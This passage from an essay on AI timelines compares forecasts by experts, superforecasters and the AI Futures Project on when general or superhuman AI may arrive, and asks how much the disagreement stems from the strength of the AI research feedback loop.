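The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives much later dates. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. To qualify, an AI had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. It also had to be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

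The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, but expected it in 2047. If it did happen before 2100, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039. Multiplying by 80% gives the experts' overall chances, roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | What they forecast | Answer |
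|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better at AI research than the best human team | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
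| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

Others are in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

The institute's panel has underestimated AI before. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that the longest software task a model could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours long. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes an earlier example. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although that meant solving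 only five of fifteen problems.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. This is a good reason to expect AI before the panel's dates, but it doesn't show that it will arrive in 2027. Many of these predictions were about tests that a computer can score, and much professional work has no such test.

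### How much of the disagreement is about the loop?

Someone could accept the first row of the table and still agree with the panel, because an AI could be the best at AI research without being better than professionals in every office job. The second row is a fairer comparison, and the different definitions explain little of the gap between the forecasts there. The panel's AI needs to beat only 90% of professionals, which should make it arrive sooner. It also has to be affordable and convince most of the panel, which might delay it by a few years but probably not by two decades. Neither forecast requires physical work, so slow progress in robotics can't explain the gap either.

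Some of the remaining gap comes from timing, since the panel answered before METR's report and the autumn's results in mathematics. The rest must come from different views of how strong the feedback loop is, or of how far AI has to go after mastering AI research.

Forecasters could separate those two by answering conditional questions. METR (2025) tried this in a pilot study, asking eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. Asking the AI Futures Project and the larger panel the same question would show how much they disagree about the loop.

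Estimates of the loop's present strength differ. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has already made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Karthik Tadepalli doubts this and thinks extra research chips explain much of the acceleration. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would sacrifice to keep the latest AI rather than return to GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. From these answers, Tadepalli calculates that the latest AI makes each researcher about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 10–12% faster.

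He expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. The survey leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI's researchers may use AI differently from Anthropic's. But even several times that gain would be well short of the AI Futures Project's figure.

Tadepalli thinks the more important disagreement is about the step after AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence to take decades think a lack of data from other fields will slow AI down. METR measured only AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds.

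The AI Futures Project's earlier work shows how uncertain the timing of that step is. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* first estimated how long people would need for each advance without help from AI, then adjusted for how much AI would speed up the work. It estimated that people would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any person, with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years. At 25 times the human pace, where the forecast starts, the estimate falls to nine months, with a range of five weeks to 15 years. The pace would rise along the way, so the actual times would be shorter.

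The last step, from that researcher to an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, had a central estimate of 95 years at the human pace, with a range of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. At 250 times that pace, the central estimate falls to less than five months, but the top of the range is still 4,000 years.
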